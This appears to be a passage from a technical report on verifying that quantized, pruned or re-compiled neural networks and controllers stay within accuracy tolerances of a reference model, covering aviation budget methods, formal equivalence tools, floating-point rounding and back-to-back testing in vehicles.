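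With a tolerance of 0.003, the 32-bit version on the embedded processor passes as easily as before, and so do the 14-bit and 16-bit integer versions. Half precision is now at the limit, with a published difference of 0.003. That figure is rounded, so the actual difference could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.0035. The other published figures are rounded too, so the correct tolerance could be anywhere from about 0.0027 to 0.0037. The published numbers are therefore too imprecise to determine whether half precision passes.

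The worst case is unlikely if the differences are ordinary rounding errors, because their signs should be unrelated to those of the model's own errors. If the two are unrelated, even differences of 0.008 on every input would lower R² by only about 0.002. Quantization can do more harm, because a format that cuts off very large values will lower the highest estimates. If the trained model already underestimates the heaviest loads, these differences add to its errors.

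Engineers who have the true answers can calculate the target's R² directly, which EASA asks for anyway. Engineers need the correct formula when the people running the comparison do not have those answers, which is the situation Valot and colleagues designed the method for.

The tolerance of 0.009 for the percentage error is relative, meaning 0.9% of the output, while the other tolerances are absolute. The published results nevertheless list them all in one column and take the smallest. A mean absolute error of 0.053 and a mean percentage error of 7.9% suggest a typical output of roughly 0.67, so 0.9% of it is about 0.006. The percentage requirement was therefore probably stricter than the published limit of 0.008, though not as strict as the corrected limit for R².

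### The second network and two puzzling failures

Valot and colleagues also tested a smaller network that calculates the loads on a helicopter, using 2,000 samples. R² and explained variance were both 0.821, above the required 0.8, and the published tolerance was 0.015. Two code generators, onnx2c and ACETONE, each produced C code whose outputs on the embedded processor differed from the trained model's by at most 0.0000007. The half-precision and 16-bit integer versions differed by 0.002 and were also within the tolerance.

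The results list a largest difference of 0.01 for both bfloat16 and 14-bit integers. This is below the tolerance of 0.015, but both formats are marked as failures. The failures could be correct if Valot and colleagues truncated the values instead of rounding them, because a true value such as 0.017 would then appear as 0.01. Otherwise, both entries are wrong under the paper's own rule.

With the correct formula, the tolerance falls from 0.015 to about 0.003, well below 0.01, and both formats fail either way. Half precision and 16-bit integers still pass. This network's bias is only −0.0003, but its mean absolute error is 0.033, more than 100 times as large. When the bias is small, the published formula gives a large tolerance, even though that is when it is furthest from the worst case.

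A failure under the budget method means that the comparison cannot guarantee that the target meets its requirement, though the target may still meet it. The bfloat16 version of the weight estimator differs by up to 0.02, but it may differ by much less on most inputs, and its R² could still be above 0.83. Before rejecting a lower-precision number format, a team can measure the performance of the version that uses it against the true answers and, if it is good enough, treat that version as the trained model.

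### Classifiers and object detectors

For a classifier, the measure is usually accuracy, and no simple formula links it to ε. Valot and colleagues instead try a series of values for ε. For each one, they calculate the lowest accuracy that could result if every score moved by up to ε. They put the results in a table, which shows the largest acceptable ε.

Engineers can derive the tolerance, ε, directly from the decision margin. Suppose a classifier labels 9,200 of 10,000 test images correctly and the requirement is 9,000. The re-implemented model may then lose 200 correct labels. Engineers sort the 9,200 correctly labeled images by margin and set aside the 200 with the smallest margins. A label cannot change while its margin exceeds 2ε, so ε must be less than half the smallest remaining margin.

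This protects the accuracy figure but allows individual decisions to change. In the example, 200 images can go from right to wrong, and any of the 800 images that were already wrong can receive a different wrong label. Such a target preserves the model's semantics under the definition that Valot and colleagues use, because it still meets every requirement that the reference met. A project that cannot accept certain decision flips, such as a change from "obstacle" to "clear runway", must add requirements that forbid them.

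Object detectors draw a box around each object, and evaluators count a detection as correct if the box overlaps the true one enough. They measure the overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the original model's box starts at the same corner but measures 90 by 45. The overlap is 4,050 / 5,000, or 81%. If the re-implemented model can move the far corner by up to 2 pixels in each direction, the worst case is a box of 88 by 43 and an overlap of 76%. At 3 pixels, it is a box of 87 by 42 and an overlap of 73%. If a correct detection needs 75% overlap, this one stays correct with a tolerance of 2 pixels but could fail with 3.

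Engineers repeat the calculation for every box in the test set, find the worst detection score for each value of ε, and again read the tolerance from a table. The calculation covers only the boxes' coordinates. A detector also assigns a class to each box, so its class scores need a tolerance as well.

### Averages and rare dangerous errors

Seven of the eight requirements for the weight estimator are averages over the whole test set, and an average can hide a single very large error. The R² requirement allows the mean squared error to rise by 0.00035. Over 4,288 samples, that is a total squared error of about 1.5, and a single error of 1.2 would use nearly all of it. An error of 1.2 is large, since the true weights typically vary by only about 0.18 around their mean. Yet a target that made this error on one sample and agreed with the reference on the other 4,287 would meet all seven average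 requirements and fail only the limit on the largest error.

The tolerance test rejects this target because it applies to every input separately, and 1.2 is far more than 0.008. Comparing the outputs one by one is therefore much better at finding rare new errors than measuring the averages again on the target. Calculating ε from averages does not weaken this protection on the tested inputs.

The tolerance does not limit errors that the trained model already makes. The model's worst error on the test set was 0.55, about three times the typical variation in the true weights, and the target reproduces that error to within the tolerance. The requirement allowed errors of up to 1.0, more than five times the typical variation, so it can hardly have excluded anything. The published requirements for the loads network set no limit on the largest error. Whether such errors are dangerous depends on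 what the crew or another system does with the estimate, not on ε.

The tolerance also depends heavily on the accuracy requirements, which need justification. If the required R² for the weight estimator had been 0.80 instead of 0.83, the corrected tolerance from that measure would have been about 0.011 instead of 0.003. Valot and colleagues accept the requirements set by the model's designer without tracing them to the consequences of a wrong weight. EASA expects that link, since it wants the measured performance fed back into the aircraft's safety assessment. Without it, the method derives a tolerance from an accuracy target but does not show that the tolerance is safe.

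Most of the usual measures also treat overestimates and underestimates alike. Underestimating a helicopter's weight could lead a crew to expect more climbing power than it has, while overestimating it would mainly reduce the payload. The budget method can account for this difference if the requirements set a separate limit for each direction. Suppose engineers decide that the model may never underestimate the weight of a heavily loaded helicopter by more than 0.20, and the trained model's worst underestimate in those flights is 0.19. The same argument as for the maximum error then gives a tolerance of 0.01 for that group. Separate limits for rare conditions, such as extreme cold or high altitude, work in the same way and keep many routine samples from hiding a few bad ones.

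### A bound measured on samples

The budget argument is a proof, but it relies on a bound, ε, measured on the test inputs. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that EASA's focus on the test set may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation. For example, the flights in a test set may never reach the values at which a number format overflows.

They suggest stating the bound as a probability, so the model description would contain the tolerance and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. If none of 4,288 independent samples exceeds the tolerance, engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.07% of such inputs will. Samples taken seconds apart on the same flight are very similar, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent samples.

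More samples are easy to obtain because the comparison doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. Engineers can use unlabelled flight recordings or generate inputs across the whole permitted range. About three million independent inputs without a failure would lower the limit to one in a million. That limit applies only to individual outputs, and only if the test inputs are drawn in the same way as those in use. If an output affects the next input, small differences can build up, so engineers have to test the whole loop.

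The missing proof matters less when the measured difference is far below the tolerance. On the embedded processor, the weight estimator's largest difference was more than 4,000 times smaller than even the corrected tolerance. Ordinary rounding error is very unlikely to be that much larger on an untested input, so engineers can concentrate on faults such as overflow or a wrongly handled special value. In half precision, the largest difference was only just below the tolerance, so an input slightly less favourable than the worst of the 4,288 tested could produce a difference that exceeds it. Only a proof that covers the whole range of inputs would rule that out.

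## Proving the bound for every input

Several research groups have built tools that take two neural networks and try to prove that they are ε-equivalent or Top-1 equivalent for every input in a region, so engineers need not rely on a sample. Most of the experiments compare a network with a version of itself that is smaller or needs less compute, made by quantization, retraining or *pruning*, which removes weights or whole units that contribute little.

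### Two definitions that depend on a region

Write r(x) for the reference's scores on an input x, t(x) for the target's scores, and X for the region. The two networks are ε-equivalent on X if, for every x in X and every class i,

|tᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x)| ≤ ε

Two models r and t are Top-1 equivalent on a set of inputs X if, for every x in X, the same class has the highest score in both r(x) and t(x).

Neither property implies the other. If the target doubles every score, the chosen class stays the same, but the scores may change a lot. A small ε does not guarantee the same class when the top scores are nearly tied, because the guarantee holds only if the chosen class's margin exceeds 2ε. Both definitions cover a single calculation, so they do not directly limit the error of a controller whose outputs affect its next inputs.

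ε-equivalence needs a region because differences usually grow with the input. Suppose the reference calculates 1.9x and the target has rounded the weight to 2. The difference is at most 0.2 for x between −2 and 2, but it is 100 at x = 1,000, and no ε covers every number.

A proof of Top-1 equivalence needs a limited input region because two networks with different weights usually put the boundary between two classes in slightly different places, and they disagree on every input in between. Teuber, Kern and Janzen (2025) conclude in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that proving Top-1 equivalence over a large region is typically impossible for a pruned network. Earlier studies therefore often used small regions around single inputs, such as one photograph whose pixels may each vary by a few grey levels. Such a proof does not cover any other photograph. To cover normal operation, engineers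 have to base the region on the system's operating limits, such as the range of each sensor.

Both properties are hard to prove in general. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) showed that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for networks with ReLU units, and the 2025 paper showed the same for Top-1 equivalence. Anyone can check a counterexample by running both networks on it, but no known algorithm can rule out counterexamples in a manageable time for every network.

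### Carrying the difference forward

Both networks receive the same input, so some combinations of their outputs can never occur, such as the highest output of one with the lowest output of the other. The obvious method, which is to compute each network's output range separately and subtract, includes these impossible combinations.

*Differential verification* keeps track of the difference itself. It starts at the input, where the difference is zero, and updates the difference at every layer:

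new difference = (target's weights × old difference) + (change in weights × reference's values)

If the layer also adds constants, the change in those constants is added too. When the two sets of weights are nearly equal, the second term is small, and the difference stays small from layer to layer.

A ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, can shrink a difference but cannot enlarge it or change its sign. The difference passes through unchanged if the unit's input is positive in both networks, and becomes zero if the input is negative in both. If the tool cannot determine which case applies, it has to allow for every value between zero and the original difference.

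A network with one input and two ReLU units is small enough to work by hand. The target here is the reference with its weights rounded to whole numbers:

r(x) = ReLU(1.9x) + ReLU(−1.1x)

t(x) = ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x lies between −2 and 2, and engineers want to prove ε-equivalence for ε = 0.25. They bound each network separately and find that the first unit is at most 3.8 in the reference and 4 in the target, while the second unit is at most 2.2 in the reference and 2 in the target. Each output therefore lies between 0 and 6, so these bounds allow a difference anywhere from −6 to 6.

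Differential verification does much better. Before the ReLU, the difference is 0.1x in both units, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.2:

| Region | Difference after unit 1 | Difference after unit 2 | Difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| −2 to 0 | 0 | −0.2 to 0 | −0.2 to 0 |

The first bound, 0.4, is too loose to prove that the difference stays within 0.25. The tool therefore splits the region in half and computes a bound for each half. In both networks, unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off on the right half, while unit 1 is off and unit 2 is on on the left half. The difference never exceeds 0.2 on either half, which completes the proof.

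If the engineers had asked for ε = 0.15, no amount of splitting would have proved the bound, because x = 2 is a counterexample. The reference gives 3.8 there and the target gives 4, a difference of 0.2.

The search ends when every piece of the region has a tight enough bound or when the tool finds a counterexample. It can also run out of time without settling whether the bound holds. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) describes a tool that reports either a proof or "undetermined". VeryDiff, the tool from the 2025 paper, also looks for counterexamples by running both networks at the centre of each piece and at the inputs where its bounds are worst.

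Plain number ranges lose information when the same input appears twice. For x between −1 and 1, subtracting the range of x from the range of 3x gives −4 to 4, although 3x − x is 2x, which lies between −2 and 2. NeuroDiff stores each bound as a formula in the inputs for as long as it can, so that terms can cancel.

Paulsen and Wang show how much this helps on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each, again with weights rounded to whole numbers. Bounding each network separately puts the difference between −21.83 and 21.12. An earlier differential tool, ReluDiff, which often falls back on plain numbers, gives −3.11 to 2.56. Keeping formulas through the ReLU units gives −1.97 to 1.42. Giving one uncertain unit its own symbol, so that its error can partly cancel in later layers, gives −1.65 to 1.18.

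### What the tools have proved

Most of the experiments use two sets of networks. The first, ACAS Xu, is a family of 45 small networks that advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Each has five inputs, 300 hidden units and five output scores from −0.5 to 0.5. The second is networks of many sizes trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, usually 28 by 28 pixels.

| Tool | Networks and change | Property | Proved | Time |
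|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroDiff | ACAS Xu, weights cut from 32 to 16 bits | ε = 0.05 | All | 35 minutes in total |
| NeuroDiff | ACAS Xu, weights cut from 32 to 16 bits | ε = 0.01 | All but 5 | 4.6 hours in total |
| NeuroDiff | Digits, four layers of 1,024 units, 16-bit weights, 15 pixels free to vary | ε = 1 | 100 of 100 | 4 minutes in total |
| NeuroDiff | The same digit network, 27 pixels free to vary | ε = 1 | 83 of 100 | 14 hours in total |
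| NNEquiv | Two ACAS Xu networks, each against a retrained copy and a smaller one | ε = 0.05 | 4 of 4 | 85 to 327 seconds each |
| NNEquiv | Digits at 8 by 8 pixels, networks of different sizes | Top-1 | 4 of 4 | 13 to 707 seconds each |

The times are not directly comparable, because NeuroDiff used up to 12 processor threads and NNEquiv used one. NeuroDiff was also limited to 30 minutes per task. For the digit network, NeuroDiff could prove the bound ε = 1 when every pixel of an image varied by up to 6 of the 255 grey levels.

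NNEquiv, the tool from the 2021 paper, instead splits the input region into pieces on which both networks are linear. A network is linear once each ReLU unit is fixed as on or off. NNEquiv passes the whole region through the reference and then through the target, splitting it where a unit could be either. The largest difference on each final piece is then easy to calculate. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so the tool first uses approximate bounds to avoid many of the splits. This and other shortcuts cut the total time for nine pairs of networks from 15 hours to 26 minutes.

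Differential verification is usually the better fit for a re-implemented model, because the model's weights are normally close to the original's. ReluDiff, a differential verifier, quickly verified an ACAS Xu network whose weights had changed by 0.00009 on average, but it timed out at the smaller values of ε on retrained networks, where the average change was 0.48. NNEquiv could handle the retrained networks but is the weaker choice for truncated weights. Matching units in the original and truncated networks switch on at almost the same inputs, which leaves extremely thin pieces of the input space that cause numerical problems.

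VeryDiff extends the differential method, and its developers tested it on pruned networks. It proved ε-equivalence in 150 ACAS Xu tasks and 352 digit tasks, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved it in 121 and 175. On the ACAS Xu tasks that both solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster. In a separate comparison, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu tasks and 457 digit tasks, while NeuroDiff proved 121 and 410.

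A tool that is good at proving equivalence is not necessarily good at finding counterexamples. On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62, probably because α,β-CROWN includes methods for attacking a network. NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 of 900 small regions that each contained a known disagreement, averaging under three seconds on those it solved. It therefore makes sense to search for a counterexample for a few minutes before spending hours on a proof.

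### Agreement where the reference is confident

A bound on the difference does little to help prove Top-1 equivalence, because when the top two outputs are nearly tied, even a small difference can still change which one ranks first. VeryDiff's developers found that tracking the difference even slowed such proofs down.

Suppose the two-unit network's output is the score for "obstacle" and the score for "clear" is always 1. At x = 0.51 the reference gives 0.969 and chooses "clear", while the target gives 1.02 and chooses "obstacle". The networks are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.25 but not Top-1 equivalent, because they choose different labels for every x between 0.5 and about 0.526, and between −1 and about −0.909.

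Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, *δ-Top-1 equivalence*. It requires both networks to output the same class on every input in the region where the reference's softmax gives its top class a probability of at least δ, with δ at least one half. Where that probability is lower, the target may output any class.

The condition works because confidence guarantees a margin. If a class has a probability of at least δ, its score exceeds every other score by at least

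ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9 this is about 2.2. In the two-unit example, the obstacle score changes by at most 0.2 and the other score does not change, so a margin above 0.2 is enough. A probability of 55% guarantees that margin. The two networks therefore agree for every x from −2 to 2 at which the reference is at least 55% confident, even though full Top-1 equivalence does not hold.

By the same formula, two networks proven to be ε-equivalent must choose the same class wherever the confidence δ satisfies ln(δ / (1 − δ)) > 2ε. NeuroDiff proved ε = 1 for the digit network, so a confidence of 89% guarantees that the classes agree.

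VeryDiff uses the margin as a simpler substitute for the softmax condition. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two classes. With ten classes and δ = 0.9, an output can exceed each of the other nine by the required margin and still have a probability of only 50%, so VeryDiff has to prove agreement on more inputs than the definition requires. It may therefore fail to verify models that meet the definition, but the substitution cannot make it accept models that don't.

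The developers tested the property on networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where the need for fast decisions makes pruning attractive. The regions were boxes measured in standard deviations of the inputs, rather than small neighbourhoods of single examples. VeryDiff proved 77 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the cases both could solve, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster.

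Some of these guarantees cover very little. For three networks, both tools could prove agreement only where the reference was at least 99.99999% confident. Such a result should be reported with the share of recorded inputs that reach the threshold, because a network that is almost never that confident satisfies the property almost automatically. The system also needs a rule for inputs below the threshold, such as sending them to a person.

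### A bound that may fail on part of the region

One bad input is enough to defeat a proof of ε-equivalence, however rare that input is. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, offer a probabilistic certificate that allows exceptions. It has two settings:

- the error level, ε, is the largest difference in output that counts as acceptable;
- the confidence level, γ, is the smallest share of the region, by volume, on which the difference must stay within ε.

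With γ = 0.9999, the difference may exceed ε on at most one ten-thousandth of the region. SimCert calculates this share from bounds that hold over the whole region. It draws no samples, so γ is not a statistical confidence level, which allows for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

SimCert first carries linear bounds on the difference between the two networks through their layers, as NeuroDiff does. It then treats the inputs as independent random numbers and applies Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average if its variance is small. If pruning has removed a unit from the target, SimCert replaces it with one that always outputs zero, so that the layers still match.

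Li and colleagues give an example with one input, x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The difference in output is between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance ε is 0.5. Using Bernstein's inequality, they certify that the difference is acceptable on at least 23.6% of the region. An earlier method used Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the variance and gives 13.9%.

Both figures are far too conservative. The upper bound never exceeds 0.43, and the lower bound falls below −0.5 only when x is below −0.556, which is 22% of the region, so the difference is acceptable on at least 78% of it. This is easy to calculate directly for one input, but a general inequality is much quicker for thousands.

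In the largest experiment, Li and colleagues pruned an image network with five layers of 2,048 units and let 30 pixels vary. At γ = 0.9999, they could certify a range of variation 9% to 20% larger than a worst-case proof allowed. This gain is modest, given that the certificate does not limit the size of the difference on the excluded part of the region. Volume is also a poor measure of how often an input occurs, and neighbouring pixels in a real camera image change together, so they are not independent. Engineers lose little by using the worst-case range when that proof succeeds. The probabilistic certificate is more useful when the proof fails and someone can justify the assumed distribution of inputs.

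### Real numbers and rounded ones

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that differential verification assumes that both networks calculate with exact real numbers. If engineers move a 32-bit model to another chip without changing its weights, the two networks are the same function in exact arithmetic. A tool that assumes exact arithmetic would therefore prove that their difference is zero, even though the two chips produce different outputs. Such a proof accounts for changes to the weights but not for hardware rounding.

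Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by calculating a lower and an upper bound at each step and rounding them outwards, so that the exact result always lies between them. Szász and colleagues prove that the deployed network's result may still lie outside these bounds.

This can happen on a computer that keeps three significant digits. The exact sum of 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100 is 0.8. Suppose the verifier groups it as (0.4 + 0.4) + (100 − 100). Nothing needs rounding, so its lower and upper bounds are both 0.8. The deployed program adds from left to right. Each time it adds 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, so it gets 0 after subtracting 100. This result is outside the verifier's bounds, even though they are correct for the exact sum.

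The theorem covers standard floating-point formats with any fixed rounding rule, provided that the deployed program may add the terms in any order. Under these conditions, for some inputs and some order of addition in the verifier, the bounds miss a result that the program can produce. Neural networks consist largely of sums, so they have the same problem. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, because it only describes the ideal network more accurately. Researchers have also constructed networks that pass verification but behave differently in certain deployment environments.

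Szász and colleagues also prove that the bounds do cover the deployed output if the program always adds in one known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. Software that fixes the order of additions therefore makes both testing and proof easier. If the order can vary, the verifier would need to find the one that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the terms by size is not enough to find it, and the researchers suspect that the problem is computationally very hard.

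Murray avoids the need to know the order by using the standard worst-case bound on rounding, which holds for every order of additions. His certificate concerns one network and one input. It guarantees that the network, running in floating point, chooses the same class for every input within a given distance of that one. For each competing class, the following must be positive:

margin − (L × distance) − (rounding at the input) − (rounding anywhere within the distance)

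The margin is how far the chosen class leads on the actual machine, and L is the most that this lead can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose the margin is 2.0, L is 5 and the distance is 0.3. Without rounding, the remaining margin is 2.0 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the two rounding terms are 0.01 and 0.02, the remaining margin is 0.47, which is still positive, so the certificate holds.

Murray bounds the rounding error layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by at most a certain factor, and it adds new rounding error that grows with the number of terms and the size of the values. The method also checks at every layer that no number can become too large for the format. A proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, has verified the theory but not the Python program that issues the certificates.

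In 32-bit arithmetic, allowing for rounding usually reduced the number of certificates only slightly. On a digit classifier, the share of test images with a certificate fell from 95.7% to 95.5%. But on a network for small colour photographs, it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Murray raised this share to 33.0% by also running the network in double precision and measuring the actual rounding error. After an initial calculation of up to a few minutes per network, each certificate took 2 to 16 milliseconds.

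In half precision, the method certified nothing at all. It would therefore be no help with the half-precision version of the helicopter weight estimator.

For ordinary 32-bit networks, the difference between real and rounded arithmetic seems to matter little in practice. Murray searched for failures in three normally trained image networks whose certificates assumed real arithmetic. He found them only for input changes of about two millionths or less. At the distances people normally use, he found no failures near any certified test image. The search could have missed some failures, and the result depends on rounding errors being tiny, which a certificate based on real arithmetic does not check.

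Engineers could combine the two kinds of proof. Let r and t be the exact outputs of the two ideal networks, and r* and t* the outputs that the machines actually produce. Then

|t* − r*| ≤ |t* − t| + |t − r| + |r − r*|

Differential verification bounds the difference between the two models in exact arithmetic, and a rounding analysis such as Murray's bounds the rounding error of each implementation. If the models differ by at most 0.05 in exact arithmetic and rounding adds at most 0.001 for each implementation, the computed outputs differ by at most 0.052. All three bounds must hold on the same input region, and the rounding analysis must match the hardware in use. Murray leaves fused operations and special-purpose accelerators to future work.

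### How large a network the tools can handle

The largest pair of networks in these studies is SimCert's, with about 23 million weights in each. NeuroDiff also calculated the worst-case bounds for that pair. The digit network on which Paulsen and Wang tested NeuroDiff has about 4 million weights, and an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000.

The size of the input region, like the number of weights, limits what can be proved, because a larger region needs more splitting. On the same digit network, NeuroDiff averaged 2.4 seconds per attempt when 15 of the 784 pixels could vary. When 27 could vary, it averaged more than eight minutes, and 17 of the 100 attempts ended without an answer.

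Proofs that cover floating-point execution have been done on smaller networks. One network Murray tested has five layers of 1,024 units, or about 4 million weights. Another approach translates the network into C and checks it with a general program verifier. Murray reports that the largest network in Manino and colleagues' benchmark for such verifiers has 170,000 parameters, and that the verifiers solve few of the benchmark's problems. Methods that resemble Murray's but ignore rounding in the network now work on models with billions of parameters, but they certify that a single network is stable, not that two networks agree.

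A language model such as Qwen3-8B has about 350 times as many weights as SimCert's largest network. It is also a transformer, a structure that Li and colleagues leave to future work.

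## Testing controllers whose outputs affect their next inputs

A *controller* is a program that repeatedly reads the state of a system and sends it a command, as cruise control does with a car's speed and throttle. Two implementations of the same controller may send slightly different first commands, which leave the car in slightly different states, so their next inputs differ too. A tolerance test on single inputs, or a proof of ε-equivalence, limits the difference in one command but not how far apart two cars using these implementations can be at the end of a journey.

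### How a small difference grows

Suppose a lane-keeping controller runs ten times a second, and x is the car's distance from the centre of the lane. At each step, the reference steers the car back by a tenth of that distance, so x shrinks to 0.9x. The target does the same, but with an error e that is never larger than ε:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + e, with a = 0.9 and |e| ≤ ε

If both cars start in the centre, the reference's car stays there, and x is the gap between the two. The gap is largest if the error always has its full size and the same sign. After n steps it is then

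ε + aε + a²ε + … + aⁿ⁻¹ε = ε · (1 − aⁿ) / (1 − a)

For a = 0.9, this stays below ε / (1 − a), which is ten times ε. If a is above 1, every step enlarges the gap left by earlier steps, and it grows without limit. An error of 1 cm per step gives:

| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 50 | 9.9 cm | 50 cm | 11.6 m |
| 100 | just under 10 cm | 1 m | 1.4 km |

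A tolerance test on single inputs cannot distinguish these three cases, because the error per step is 1 cm in all of them.

Engineers can also use the formula to set the tolerance. If the largest permitted gap is 5 cm, they can allow an error of up to 5 mm per step when a is 0.9, but only 0.5 mm when a is 0.99. The permitted gap can come from a safety requirement, as in the aviation budget method.

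The sign of the error matters as much as its size. With a = 0.9, a 1 cm error that alternates between left and right keeps the car within about half a centimetre of the centre once the motion settles, while a constant 1 cm error pushes it almost 10 cm off centre. Successive inputs to a controller are usually similar, so a quantized controller can make nearly the same error many times in a row. A test report should therefore include the average signed error as well as the maximum.

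A growing gap between the target and the reference is not always dangerous. If the target drives 0.1 metres per second faster, it will be 360 metres ahead after an hour and may be just as safe. A tiny difference may determine whether a robot heading straight for a post passes it on the left or the right, and both routes may be fine. It is better to compare quantities that matter for safety, such as the distance to the lane edge or to the car in front, than to compare positions alone.

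### Back-to-back testing in road vehicles

Car makers often design a controller as a graphical model and use a code generator to turn it into C code. In *back-to-back testing*, engineers run the model (the reference) and the compiled code (the target) on the same inputs and compare the outputs. *Evaluate Status of Back-to-Back Testing for Software Units*, a guide from MathWorks, the maker of the modelling tool Simulink, describes comparing the outputs at every time step.

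ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety functions from ASIL A, the least demanding level, to ASIL D. A table adapted from the standard by Rapita Systems, a testing-tool company, lists back-to-back testing as "recommended" for levels A and B and "highly recommended" for C and D, wherever there is a model to compare with.

Guidance for these tests lets engineers choose the size of the tolerance. Reactive Systems' *Use Cases*, part of another tool's manual, calls for outputs that are "reasonably close". It also calls for testing the model against its requirements beforehand, and for test inputs that exercise most of both the model and the code. MathWorks applies a tolerance to each signal if the user has specified one.

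Thiele and Sahlin (2016) point out in *Translation validation and traceability concept from acausal hybrid models to generated code* that the right comparison rule depends on the application and the signal. For example, a steering angle and a warning light need different rules.

Sexton (2014), in *Get Confidence In Generated Code*, recommends setting small default tolerances before the comparison. Without them, harmless rounding differences take up engineers' time and make the test unpopular.

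Sexton also recommends running the final code on the target processor. Engineers who only read the C code, or run it on a PC, would miss a fault in the compiler for the car's processor. Even on the target processor, back-to-back testing does not check timing, which Thiele and Sahlin leave to tests with the real hardware connected.

Back-to-back tests usually feed both versions a prepared series of inputs, so an output never changes the next input and errors can build up only inside the controller. Many controllers keep a running total of past deviations, which lets them correct for a steady crosswind. If that total drifts by 0.001 per step at ten steps per second, the drift reaches 0.1 after ten seconds and 36 after an hour, so a ten-second test with a tolerance of 0.5 would miss it.

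Engineers test the whole loop by letting each implementation drive its own simulated car from the same starting point. Prepared inputs are still useful for finding the cause of a difference, because both implementations then receive the same data.

### Simulators that do not repeat their own runs

A comparison in simulation is informative only if repeating a run gives the same result. Many driving simulators are built on game engines, which are designed more for speed than repeatability. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, tested CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal Engine. They sent cars and pedestrians along fixed routes at a T-junction, 1,000 times per scenario, and recorded their positions every tenth of a second. They left out the self-driving system that such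 simulations normally test, so the variation in position came from the simulator and the computer.

They chose a tolerance of 1 cm. A tolerance of 1 metre would be too coarse to tell a collision from a near miss, while a trillionth of a metre would raise alarms over harmless rounding. They also ran other software alongside the simulator to see how a busy computer affected it. The largest deviations were:

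| Scenario | All runs | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | under 0.001 cm |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | under 0.001 cm | under 0.001 cm |

Collisions and a heavily loaded computer caused most of the variation. About five seconds after one collision, a second car that had not been involved began to deviate too. Chance and colleagues therefore suggest ending each run at the first collision. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation but did not remove it, and tying the simulator to a single processor core reduced the variation by only 2%.

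Large deviations can be rare. In an early test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were more than 10 cm off. At that rate, a team that repeats a run 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no large deviation.

Chance and colleagues recommend using the maximum deviation because an average would hide such cases, but their measure can hide them too. They calculate the standard deviation of a road user's position across the repeated runs at each moment and take the largest of these values. If three runs in 1,000 are 10 cm off in the same direction, the standard deviation is only about 0.55 cm, which is within the tolerance. The largest distance between any two runs is a safer measure.

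As with a language-model server, engineers should first compare the reference with itself, here on the same computer and at the same load. The controller needs to be running because it reacts to the simulator's variation and may reduce or amplify it. If engineers cannot make the runs repeatable enough, they have to compare how often each implementation breaks a safety limit over many runs.

### Bounding the gap between two neural controllers

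Simulation covers only the runs that engineers try. *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024) bounds how far apart two systems with different controllers can be after a given number of steps if they start in the same state. The two controllers soon receive different inputs, so the bound requires a stronger property than ε-equivalence, called *(L, ε)-conformance*. Two controllers have this property if their outputs differ by at most Lδ + ε whenever their inputs differ by at most δ.

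Engineers who have already proved ε-equivalence can obtain this property from the reference's own sensitivity. Suppose the reference r receives input x and the target t receives input y. Then

|r(x) − t(y)| ≤ |r(x) − r(y)| + |r(y) − t(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| + ε

Here L is the most that the reference's output can change per unit of change in its input.

Habeeb and colleagues consider systems in which the next state is A times the current state plus B times the command, where A and B are tables of fixed numbers. ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the largest factors by which these can magnify a difference. If the gap is now Δ, the commands differ by at most LΔ + ε, so

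next gap ≤ ‖A‖ · Δ + ‖B‖ · (LΔ + ε) = h · Δ + ‖B‖ · ε, with h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖ · L

This has the same form as the lane-keeping example, with h in place of a. After k steps, the gap is at most

‖B‖ · ε · (1 − hᵏ) / (1 − h)

Habeeb and colleagues applied the bound to a simulated rocket landing in which a network chooses the thrust from the height and speed. With L = 1 and ε = 2, h is 1.101, and the combined gap in height and speed after ten steps is at most 3.20. When they made height and speed each lose 20% of their value at every step, h fell to 0.901 and the ten-step bound fell to 1.3079.

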